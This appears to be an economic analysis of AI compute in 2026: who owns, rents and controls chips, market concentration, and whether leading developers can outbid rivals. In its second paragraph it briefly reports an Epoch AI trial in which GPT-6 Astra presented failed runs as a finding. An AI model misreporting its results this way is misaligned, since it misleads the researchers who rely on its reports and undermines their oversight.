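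Agents already do a lot of this work. By mid-August 2026, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, 100 researchers and their agents would do the work of 410 people. A rival with 100 equally good researchers and a tenth of the agents would do the work of 131. The tenfold gap in agents would produce only about a threefold gap in total labor, because people on both sides still do a good part of the work.

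The real gap is probably smaller, since a day of an agent's work is worth less than a day of a person's when the work needs judgment. In Epoch AI's trial, GPT-6 Astra reported failed runs as a finding, which would have been just as wrong with ten times the chips. But as agents do more of the work, the gap gets closer to ten to one. With 31 days of agent work for each human day, the same two developers would have the labor of 3,200 and 410 people, or almost eight to one.

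### Selling AI services

Sales come closest to the simple case in which ten times the chips means ten times the output. One customer's request rarely depends on another's, and buyers currently want more than developers can supply, so both companies sell everything they can produce. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

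Extra chips may add no revenue once supply catches up with demand. Suppose the larger company can supply ten units and the smaller company can supply one, but customers want only six at the current price of $1. If customers have no preference between two equally good models, the smaller company sells its one unit and the larger sells five, leaving half its chips idle. If halving the price sells all eleven units, the larger company still earns $5, while the smaller one now earns 50 cents. The larger company's extra chips have halved its rival's revenue without raising its own, and customers have gained the most.

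Customers' own bottlenecks limit how much they will pay for AI. If their staff can't use more output, they won't buy it from any company. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic first estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth. Anthropic lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks on which its models fail, then adjusted it again for essential tasks that AI can't speed up.

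Even so, money is the most useful prize in any of these contests because it can pay for laboratories, engineers and more chips. A developer can be ten times as successful as its rivals at selling AI, then spend the revenue on whatever limits it elsewhere, though rivals might still outbid it for chips.

### Do bottlenecks last?

Defenders of the computing-power argument reply that bottlenecks move as AI takes over more of the work. In scenarios from Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which analyzed 207,000 research sessions, current models could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every nonphysical step, output could rise 15- or 16-fold. These are scenarios, not forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

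Companies can also pay to remove a physical bottleneck. Blekhman describes a startup called Capable that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its system's six parts designs drugs, while others make the compounds quickly and test them in cells and mice. Capable got faster mainly by building a better laboratory, which a company with fewer chips could do too.

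Automating more tasks makes a lead in computing power more valuable, but cheaper computing has the opposite effect. A project might require 90 days of AI work at the smaller company, nine at the larger, and ten days of other work at both.

| Situation | Smaller company | Larger company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 days | 19 days | 5.3 |
| AI becomes ten times as efficient for both | 19 days | 10.9 days | 1.7 |
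| AI becomes 100 times as efficient for both | 10.9 days | 10.1 days | 1.1 |
| AI becomes ten times as efficient and takes over nine of the ten other days | 19 days | 2.8 days | 6.8 |

If AI gets cheaper but can't do any new tasks, both companies end up waiting for the same ten days of other work, and the larger fleet hardly matters. If AI also learns to do that work, the gap widens again. The last row assumes that the newly automated work takes the smaller company nine days and the larger one 0.9.

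So far, AI thinking seems to be getting cheaper faster than the rest of the work is being automated. Scientists' backlogs of untested ideas are growing, and so is Anthropic's list of unfixed flaws. AI research is the most likely exception, because its experiments already run on chips and judgment is the main thing left to automate.

Some steps, such as a trial that has to follow patients for a year, will stay slow even if AI can manage them. A company with more money can run several such trials at once and make better use of the results, but it can't get the first result any sooner than a rival that starts on the same day.

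## Who owns, rents and controls the chips today?

Five technology companies own most of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have two of the best models, rent nearly all their computing power, mostly from those five companies. One of the five, Google, also competes with them. Computing power therefore looks more concentrated by ownership than by use.

### The owners

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI computing power it tracks, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the five had about 14 million. Google had about five million, a quarter of the total and more than any other company.

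Companies rarely say how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates their purchases from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia told investors that its five largest customers accounted for a little over half of its data-center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. Financial analysts have estimated each one's share of earlier revenue. Epoch AI's estimated shares for 2025 are about 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% for Oracle.

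Epoch AI then checked these shares against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's spending that year, which seemed unlikely for a company investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI therefore raised the figure to 13%.

Google leads despite its modest share of Nvidia's sales because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, which made up about three-quarters of its fleet. Amazon also designs its own chip, Trainium.

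The ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI explains that they also use an informal definition of ownership. Outside investors may own part of a data center that the researchers assign to one technology company, and lenders may hold the data center's chips as collateral.

The total has grown a lot since then. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, the main designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, buyers would have received another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, which would bring the total to about 42 million.

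The hyperscalers probably still own most of the chips. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, reports that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter. That would be about 22% of all new computing power, the same share as in late 2025. But Anthropic planned to start buying its own TPUs in 2026, so they no longer all belong to Google, which makes Google's share harder to estimate.

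### The users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference. SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI, which SpaceX has since bought.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Share of the five | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
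| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | SpaceX |

The evidence is best for OpenAI and SpaceXAI. OpenAI has said that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. The researchers convert this into a number of chips using the known power draw of each type of chip and Nvidia's sales, which show roughly which types a developer would have added each year. As a check, they divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million chips, close to the figure in the table. SpaceX has published chip counts for its main data centers.

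Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the two companies' spending. Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but the memo implies that it had about three-quarters as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

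The Google DeepMind estimate involves the most guesswork:

1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were up and running. That leaves 3.42 million.
2. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing power serves its cloud business.
3. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall.
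4. 46% of 3.42 million is about 1.58 million.

If the true share were a third, DeepMind would have about 1.1 million and rank below Anthropic. We can't tell from these figures whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Assuming chips take three months to install, only about 16 million of the 20 million sold were probably running, and the five used 38% of those. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running. The estimates of DeepMind's and Meta's use would then fall too, and the five would have used about 47% of the running chips.

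### What has changed in 2026

Anthropic still spends less on computing than OpenAI, but its spending is growing faster. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates for Epoch AI that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, Dina (2026) reports that computing took 58% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. Revenue was $17 billion, so that share comes to about $9.9 billion, in line with You's estimate.

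OpenAI's spending on computing is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to an analysis by You. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If that spending grew steadily at the threefold rate, OpenAI spent about $14 billion of it in the third quarter. Anthropic was then spending a little over 70% as much as OpenAI, up from 42% in 2025.

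Spending is only a rough guide to how many chips a company rents, because prices vary. Epoch AI used a range of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent for Anthropic's 2024 bill. At those prices, $40 billion a year would rent between 1.8 million and 3 million H100-equivalents. But some recent leases cost much more. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents from October 2026, or about $4.50 an hour for each.

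SpaceX has become a major supplier of rented chips. By mid-2026 it had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. It had leased at least 280,000 of them to Anthropic, leaving about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. Its lease to Google would reduce that to about 800,000 unless SpaceX has added chips since.

### What the other chips are doing

Most of the chips that the five leading developers don't use are already in use for other work. At the end of 2025, these chips came to about ten million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has no full breakdown, but its estimates for Google and Meta account for up to 2.7 million.

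Many of those chips run recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. Meta trains large recommender models on thousands of chips, and their recommendations support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. In mid-2025, industry analysts thought recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Google also uses AI chips for advertising, search, translation and maps.

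Cloud companies rent out another large part of the chips. Their customers include smaller AI developers, businesses that run open-weight models, and researchers working on biology, robotics, images and sound. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Microsoft may have used up to a quarter as much computing power for this as OpenAI had in total, and OpenAI's figure does not include it. Chinese companies own some of the remaining chips.

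Google and Meta could move some of these chips to their AI developers quickly. If Google had given DeepMind every chip it had running at the end of 2025, DeepMind's computing power would have more than doubled. But Google would have had to break its contracts with cloud customers and give up much of its advertising income. Meta could have made a similar move, with similar losses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such reserve, so they can add computing power only by renting or buying more chips.

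### How concentrated is it?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares, gives very different answers depending on the market. If the five leading developers were the whole market, it would be

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

This score mostly reflects the decision to count only five companies, because any market with five members scores at least 2,000, even if all five are the same size. American competition authorities would call any such market highly concentrated, since their threshold is 1,800.

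Measured against all the chips running in the world, each developer's share shrinks to 38% of what it was. The squared shares shrink to 0.38², or about 14%, of their former size, so the five developers together contribute only about 325 points. Even if just ten equal companies used all the remaining chips, the total would be about 700, below the level the authorities consider moderately concentrated.

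| Market | Index |
|---|---|
| Use, five leading developers only | about 2,200 |
| Use, all running AI chips | at least 325, probably under 1,000 |
| Ownership, all AI chips sold | at least 1,150 |
| New computing power in late 2025, by chip designer | about 4,800 |

The ownership figure uses shares of a quarter for Google and a little over a tenth for Meta, and splits the rest of the hyperscalers' 71% equally among Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. An unequal split would raise the ownership figure. The last row uses Voronoi's data, in which Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the new computing power and Google about 22%.

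So, at least at the end of 2025, a few companies owned most of the computing power, but it is doubtful that a few companies used most of it. In the table, concentration is greatest among the companies that design the chips. Owners matter most for the price of renting a chip, but the five developers are a better guide to who could run the most AI workers on a leading model, because a chip used to recommend videos isn't part of that competition.

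### Four kinds of control

Colossus 1, a data center near Memphis, shows why owning a chip and controlling it are different things. SpaceX owns its more than 220,000 GPUs. Anthropic rents all of them and decides what they run. Either company can end the lease with 90 days' notice, according to 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. A company can therefore have any of four kinds of control:

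- owning the chips
- renting them, which gives a right to use them for a fixed time
- deciding what runs on them
- being able to cut someone else off from them

| Company | Owns | Rents from | Decides what runs on | Could cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very few chips | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | The chips it rents | Users of its models |
| Anthropic | Very few chips, but is building data centers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others | The chips it rents | Users of its models |
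| Google | About a quarter of the world's computing power | SpaceX | The chips it keeps for itself | Anthropic and other tenants |
| Chip and memory makers | What they haven't yet sold | – | – | Buyers of new chips |

Deciding what runs on the chips matters most for how many AI workers a company can run. OpenAI can switch a rented chip from serving customers to research, just as Google can with a chip it owns. OpenAI can't do this with the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, and it has received no share of the revenue from that service since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on other companies' clouds and counts all the revenue as its own, but it may not be able to move those chips to research. Those chips made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing power in 2025.

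### OpenAI and Anthropic as tenants

Renting lets a young company use far more chips than it could afford to buy, but commits it to a fixed rent even though its income can vary. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that Anthropic has committed to spending more than $895 billion, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. Most of its customers pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract. If they left for an equally good model, Anthropic would still owe the rent.

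An AI company that rents computing power can protect itself by using several suppliers. *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) lists the deals in a draft of Anthropic's stock-market filing. They include $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's, $31 billion for Microsoft's and at least $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom. No single supplier could shut Anthropic down, but Amazon and Google come closest. They account for 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts that Anthropic secured in the 11 months to September, according to 龙.

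Losing Colossus 1 would hurt Anthropic less. Anthropic started 2026 with about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 added 280,000, and Amazon's expansion of a campus in Indiana added about 200,000 more, so Colossus 1 was at most a sixth of Anthropic's total by mid-2026. SpaceX would lose a tenant that pays $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second data center, so it has a strong reason not to cancel unless someone else would pay as much.

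Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It announced a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind that investment. A company that borrows to build its own data centers depends on its lenders instead of a landlord.

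### Google as landlord and rival

Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's. DeepMind can't use the chips that Google rents out, so Google has to keep weighing what it would gain from its own models against Anthropic's rent. In 2025 it gave about half of its AI computing power to the cloud business, and it planned a similar split for 2026. Google also takes a share of the revenue when its cloud customers use Anthropic's models. It can therefore profit from AI even if DeepMind falls behind.

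Google has more influence over Anthropic than its cloud contract alone gives it, because it also designs the TPUs that Anthropic is buying through Broadcom. The cloud contract and the TPUs total at least $271 billion, more than a third of the $750 billion in Parekh's account. Quartz (2026) reports that one agreement with Google and Broadcom should give Anthropic about 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, starting in 2027.

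If Google refused to renew these deals, Anthropic would have to move its work to Amazon's or Nvidia's chips while other companies are competing for them. But Google would lose one of its largest customers, probably to Amazon. Google's power over Anthropic is greatest when chips are scarce, because Google could then easily rent its chips to someone else and Anthropic would struggle to replace them.

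### The suppliers

A chip designer can't take back the chips it has sold, but it can limit how fast a buyer adds more. If the earlier estimate of 42 million H100-equivalents is right, buyers had received more than half of the world's AI computing power in the previous nine months. A developer that couldn't buy or rent new chips would fall behind within a year, even if it kept every chip it had.

Nvidia has the most power of this kind, but its largest customers are becoming less dependent on it. Chen reports that Nvidia received 26.8 cents of every dollar that the largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Unlike most small cloud companies, Google and Amazon can use chips they design themselves.

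All of these designs need high-bandwidth memory, which holds a model's parameters close to the processor. This memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A company that designs its own chips can avoid relying on Nvidia but still has to buy memory.

Large buyers can also leave small ones without supply by ordering first. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, puts Google's commitments alone at $811 billion. When supply is short, the next year's chips and memory may be sold before a smaller company can order them, even though no supplier has refused to deal with it.

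Chip suppliers also depend on their customers. Dina reports that Broadcom has agreed to backstop a $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic, which puts some of Broadcom's own money at risk if the deal fails. Broadcom would therefore lose a lot by cutting Anthropic off.

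## If models are alike, do chips still end up with a few companies?

If rival models became equally good, a few companies would probably still hold most of the chips, but they would be today's owners, such as Google and Microsoft, more than OpenAI and Anthropic. The best-known forecast that these two developers will control most of the world's computing power assumes that they earn more from each chip than anyone else. Without that advantage, they can't outbid their rivals for chips. The profit from chips then goes to their owners while chips are scarce, and to customers once there are enough.

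### The bidding argument

Revenue per megawatt is what a company earns in a year from the chips that one megawatt of power can run. Dylan Patel built his August 2026 forecast on this number:

1. A megawatt of AI chips costs $10 million to $15 million a year.
2. OpenAI once lost money serving GPT-4, but the best models now earn far more than the chips cost. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt.
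3. The two leaders can therefore pay more than anyone else for additional chips. They spend the profit on training, which keeps their models ahead.
4. Companies that earn less from their chips do better by renting them to the leaders.
5. OpenAI and Anthropic take about 30% of the capacity added in 2026 and, judging by signed contracts, 40% to 50% in 2027. If they take 70% to 80% in 2028, they will end that year with most of the world's usable computing power.

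We can check the last step with Patel's own figures. He puts the two companies at about 4 gigawatts at the start of 2026. The table uses the midpoint of each range.

| Year | World adds (gigawatts) | Share taken by the two | Their total at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 30% | 13 |
| 2027 | 50 | 45% | 35.5 |
| 2028 | 70 | 75% | 88 |

The world would have a little over 200 gigawatts by then, and the two companies would hold about 44% of it. They would have more than half of the computing power only because newer chips do more per watt. Their share would be 51% if chips installed from 2026 onward do three times as much per watt as older ones. It would drop to 39% if they took 45% of new capacity in 2028 instead of 75%. The forecast therefore depends on a large jump in their share of new capacity in 2028, and most contracts for that year haven't been signed yet.

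Josh You of Epoch AI gets a similar result from growth rates alone. Suppose the two leaders start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow 33% faster than the total, for example by quadrupling each year while the world's total triples. Their share then doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five. Josh You calls this a naive illustration. Once the leaders have most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world builds new chips.

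### Can the leaders afford it?

OpenAI and Anthropic can't get most of the new chips at today's prices of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, because almost anyone can make money at those prices. Patel thinks the two companies would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt.

They might struggle to pay that much, because they pay for all their chips but earn money from only some of them. If 40% of a developer's fleet serves customers and earns $50 million per megawatt, revenue averages $20 million per megawatt across the whole fleet. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* divides each company's annualized revenue in April 2026 by all of its capacity at the end of 2025, which gives about $21 million per megawatt for Anthropic and $12.6 million for OpenAI.

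At $50 million per megawatt, the same developer would need to earn $125 million from each megawatt that serves customers. Old leases at lower prices would reduce that amount for a few years. Patel thinks the leaders could earn $100 million or more per megawatt if nothing stops them from releasing their best models. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) estimate in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* that the leaders can already earn that much on Nvidia's GB300 chips. Their figure comes from a simulation, not company accounts, and they work at Patel's company, SemiAnalysis, so it isn't independent support for his forecast.

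### The SpaceX leases

SpaceX develops its own model, Grok, but has rented many of its chips to competitors with better models, as we would expect from the bidding argument. Fortune (2026) gives the terms of the first two leases, from which we can calculate a price per chip.

| Tenant | Nvidia GPUs | Monthly payment | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (original terms) | about 325,000 | $1.25 billion | $5.30 |
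| Google | about 110,000 | $920 million | $11.50 |

Part of the difference is that many of Anthropic's chips are older. But according to Patel, Google also paid more per megawatt, about $40 million compared with Anthropic's $25 million. Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) found in *Meta Compute* that Google's price was about four times what other cloud companies charged, and Anthropic's was about three times.

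Anthropic has since rented much more. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, and up to $120.5 billion in total by sometime in 2029. Either company can still cancel with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other.

SpaceX now earns more from renting computing power to Anthropic than from the rest of its AI business. Its AI revenue was $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Anthropic supplied 34.5% of the company's total revenue, or about $5 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. That is about half of what Anthropic spent on computing that quarter.

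The leases fit the bidding argument less well in that Google paid the highest price even though its models then trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's at agentic coding. The Next Web reports that Google wanted the chips as a stopgap while demand for its business products surged. A company that urgently needs chips may outbid one with a better model.

They also show how quickly profit can move from a developer to the company that rents it chips. Most cloud companies find a customer before they build, and accept a modest margin. SpaceX already had working chips when Anthropic and Google needed them, so it could charge based on what the chips would earn.

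### When two developers earn the same

Suppose a cloud company has 100 megawatts of chips to rent, which cost it $13 million per megawatt a year. Developer A has the better model and could earn $50 million per megawatt, while Developer B could earn $20 million. B will pay up to $20 million, so A gets all the chips by paying slightly more. A keeps about $30 million per megawatt and the cloud company makes $7 million.

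Now B releases a model as good as A's, and customers will pay the same for either. B can also earn $50 million, so it can outbid any lower offer from A. The price rises to nearly $50 million, and neither developer can gain by taking chips from the other. The cloud company makes $37 million per megawatt. Economists call this scarcity rent, the income above cost that the owner of an input earns because the input is in short supply.

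Customers gain when more chips become available, because both developers have to lower their prices to sell the extra output. Lower prices also reduce how much the developers can pay for chips.

| Situation | Each developer could earn | Price of chips | Developer A keeps | Chip owner keeps | Customers save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has the better model | A: 50, B: 20 | just over 20 | 30 | 7 | 0 |
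| Equal models, scarce chips | 50 | 50 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Equal models, more chips | 20 | 20 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Equal models, enough chips for everyone | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 37 |

All figures are in millions of dollars per megawatt a year.

The change is gradual when models are only nearly equal, because each additional gigawatt earns less than the last as customers with the most valuable work buy first. Suppose company A earns $50 million from its first megawatt and company B earns $45 million, and revenue per additional megawatt falls by $1 million for every gigawatt a company adds. If they compete for 25 gigawatts, A gets 15 and B gets 10, since both would then earn $35 million from the next megawatt. If B started at $20 million, A would get all 25.

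Equal models therefore stop the leaders from gaining share by outbidding everyone. They don't make the leaders give up the chips they already have.

Patel describes a similar case, in which OpenAI and Anthropic hold back their best models for safety or legal reasons. Other companies' models then become competitive with the ones OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The two leaders' revenue per megawatt levels off or falls, and they can't bid as much for new chips.

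Microsoft and OpenAI already have the same models. Microsoft has full access to OpenAI's models, pays none of the training costs and no longer shares the revenue. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate in their SpaceX analysis that Microsoft can earn as much per megawatt as OpenAI does, possibly $100 million, compared with only about $14 million from renting a megawatt to OpenAI. They expect Microsoft to rent three gigawatts from SpaceX at around $50 million per megawatt. If they are right, OpenAI can't outbid Microsoft, and SpaceX collects much of the gain.

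### Why equal rivals may not cut prices to cost

When two companies sell the same thing, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less. In the simplest economic theory, they keep undercutting each other until the price equals the cost. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that the price can stay above cost if companies have to build capacity before they sell.

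In Kreps and Scheinkman's model, two companies first decide how much capacity to build and then set their prices. A company that is selling all it can produce gains nothing from a price cut, because it can't serve the extra customers. Both companies know this when they build, so they build less capacity than would push the price down to cost. Under their assumptions, the result is the same as in an older model by Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which companies choose quantities and the market sets the price.

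For example, suppose that revenue per megawatt, in millions of dollars, depends on the total number of gigawatts, G, that all companies use to serve customers:

revenue per megawatt = 100 − 10 × G

Each megawatt costs $10 million a year. If two companies each build three gigawatts, revenue is $40 million per megawatt and each makes a profit of $90 billion. Neither then has a reason to build more or less. If one built a fourth gigawatt, revenue would fall to $30 million per megawatt and its profit to $80 billion. If it built only two, revenue would rise to $50 million per megawatt, but its profit would still fall to $80 billion.

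| Equal companies | Gigawatts each | Total gigawatts | Revenue per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | $55 million |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | $40 million |
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | $25 million |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | $20 million |

Even eight equal companies would earn twice their costs, but the profit goes to whoever secured the capacity at $10 million. A developer keeps the profit if it builds its own data centers or signs a long lease. If it rents by the month, it has to bid against its rivals for capacity, and most of the profit goes to the data center's owner.

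*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) uses similar reasoning to explain why competition hasn't removed the leaders' profits. No developer has enough chips to serve the whole market, so each can charge according to what its output is worth to customers. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models (the share of revenue left after paying for the chips) rose from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026. But Nishball and colleagues also think open-weight models were clearly worse at real office work, so we can't tell how much of the margin came from scarcity and how much from the better model.

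Prices in November 2026 look more like those in a market where rival models are equally good. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of model use fell 39% in a month, so customers spent only 8% more for 79% more tokens. Chip rental prices rose over the same period. We would expect roughly this pattern if developers were losing their advantage while chips stayed scarce. But the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no developer cuts its prices.

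Other evidence suggests that chips are becoming easier to get. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. In the last full week of November, rental prices rose 4.7% for Nvidia's B200 chip but fell 5.7% for the newer B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If the surplus lasts, some of the gain will shift from chip owners to customers.

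### Advantages that equal models don't remove

**Cheaper capital.** A megawatt of new capacity costs about $50 million to build. A company that repays this over five years needs about $12 million a year at 6% interest, roughly the rate Patel gives for Meta, and about $17 million at 20%, which he thinks Anthropic would be willing to pay. With these costs in the Cournot example, the company with cheaper capital builds 3.1 gigawatts and the other builds 2.6. That difference is fairly small, but if revenue fell below $17 million per megawatt a year, only the company with cheaper capital would keep building.

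Some companies may not be able to borrow at all. Stanciuc quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as writing that lenders have almost entirely stopped funding companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. Musk competes with those companies, so he has a reason to exaggerate.

Large buyers also get discounts, though these seem less important. Nishball and colleagues found that a small cloud company can pay about twice as much as a hyperscaler for networking equipment, but this adds only about 10% to the total cost of a cluster.

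A cloud company usually needs a signed customer contract before lenders will finance construction, so an AI developer that lenders trust can reserve chips long before they are made. If the developer has leased a gigawatt at $13 million per megawatt per year and the market price rises to $40 million, it saves $27 billion a year compared with a rival renting at the new price.

If the developer's model is no better than anyone else's, it gains nothing by spending those savings on more chips to serve customers, because each megawatt would cost $50 million and earn $50 million. It would buy more only if it expected to use them for something more valuable, such as research that might put its model ahead again. Patel expects the leaders to move more of their chips from customers to research for this reason. Savings from old contracts could therefore help a developer build a better model than its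 rivals.

Patel considers Meta and SpaceX the only plausible candidates for third place, because they can afford to build first and decide later how to use the chips. Ontiveros and colleagues, in their analysis of Meta, write that it can train its own models, improve its advertising, sell access to Anthropic's models or rent out the chips. Renting out just 200 megawatts at SpaceX's prices would bring in $10 billion a year.

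Smaller cloud companies can't easily copy this, because their lenders want a tenant committed for several years and wouldn't be reassured by a lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

Nvidia aims for a gross margin of around 75%, so parts and manufacturing account for only about a quarter of the price of its chips. OpenAI is designing its own chips and Anthropic is buying Google's TPUs, partly to avoid that margin. They still have to pay for design and manufacturing, and only a company that needs a very large number of chips can spread the design costs thinly enough to save money.

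Two companies with the same model can have very different revenue per megawatt if one gets more output from its chips. Nishball and colleagues show that an Nvidia B300 running one open-weight model produced about 1,000, 8,000 or 14,000 tokens a second, depending on the software techniques used. A company that got 14 times as much from each chip as its rivals could easily outbid them for chips. But such techniques spread quickly, and anyone can download good software for running models, so this advantage probably won't last unless the company keeps finding new techniques.

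**Customers who don't switch.** A business that has built its systems around one developer's products may stay even when another model is just as good. Ontiveros and colleagues think that if Meta sold Anthropic's models, as Amazon does, it would struggle to match Amazon's relationships with business customers. Amazon could then earn more per megawatt and afford to pay more for chips.

A company with a larger fleet of chips collects more user feedback. If learning from that extra feedback put its model clearly ahead, the original bidding argument would apply again.

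Several of these advantages belong mainly to chip owners. OpenAI and Anthropic may have loyal customers and good contracts, but Meta, Google and Microsoft can borrow more cheaply and build data centers without first finding a tenant.

### How smaller companies could compete

AI has so far resembled the software business, which has high development costs and low costs for each additional customer. Such industries usually end up with a few companies, because the largest can spread its development costs over the most customers. Ord suggests that smaller companies may compete if better results come increasingly from running models for longer rather than training bigger ones.

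Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on training. One completes a billion tasks and the other completes 100 million, so training costs the first company $1 per task and the second $10.

| Running cost per task | Larger company's total cost | Smaller company's total cost | Smaller company's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | $11 | 450% |
| $100 | $101 | $110 | 9% |

When running a model is expensive, both companies spend most of their money on chips, so the larger one's advantage in training hardly affects the price. Ord also notes that developers can run models in many scattered data centers, whereas training works best in a single enormous one. The owner of a few modest data centers can therefore serve customers even if it could never train a leading model.

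This depends on where developers put their additional computing power. In Ord's scenario, most of it goes to serving customers, while Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to devote a growing share to research and training. If Patel is right, development costs will keep rising and small developers will find it harder to keep up.

Companies that use open-weight models can avoid most of the training cost. Patel says it is easy to start, since a company can rent a rack of GB300 chips, download the Kimi model and free software to run it, and offer it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. He thinks almost anyone can earn more this way than the chips cost at normal prices. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, provides some support for this. It earns back the cost of its chips in ten months, according to a leaked investor call that Ontiveros and colleagues mention in their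 SpaceX analysis.

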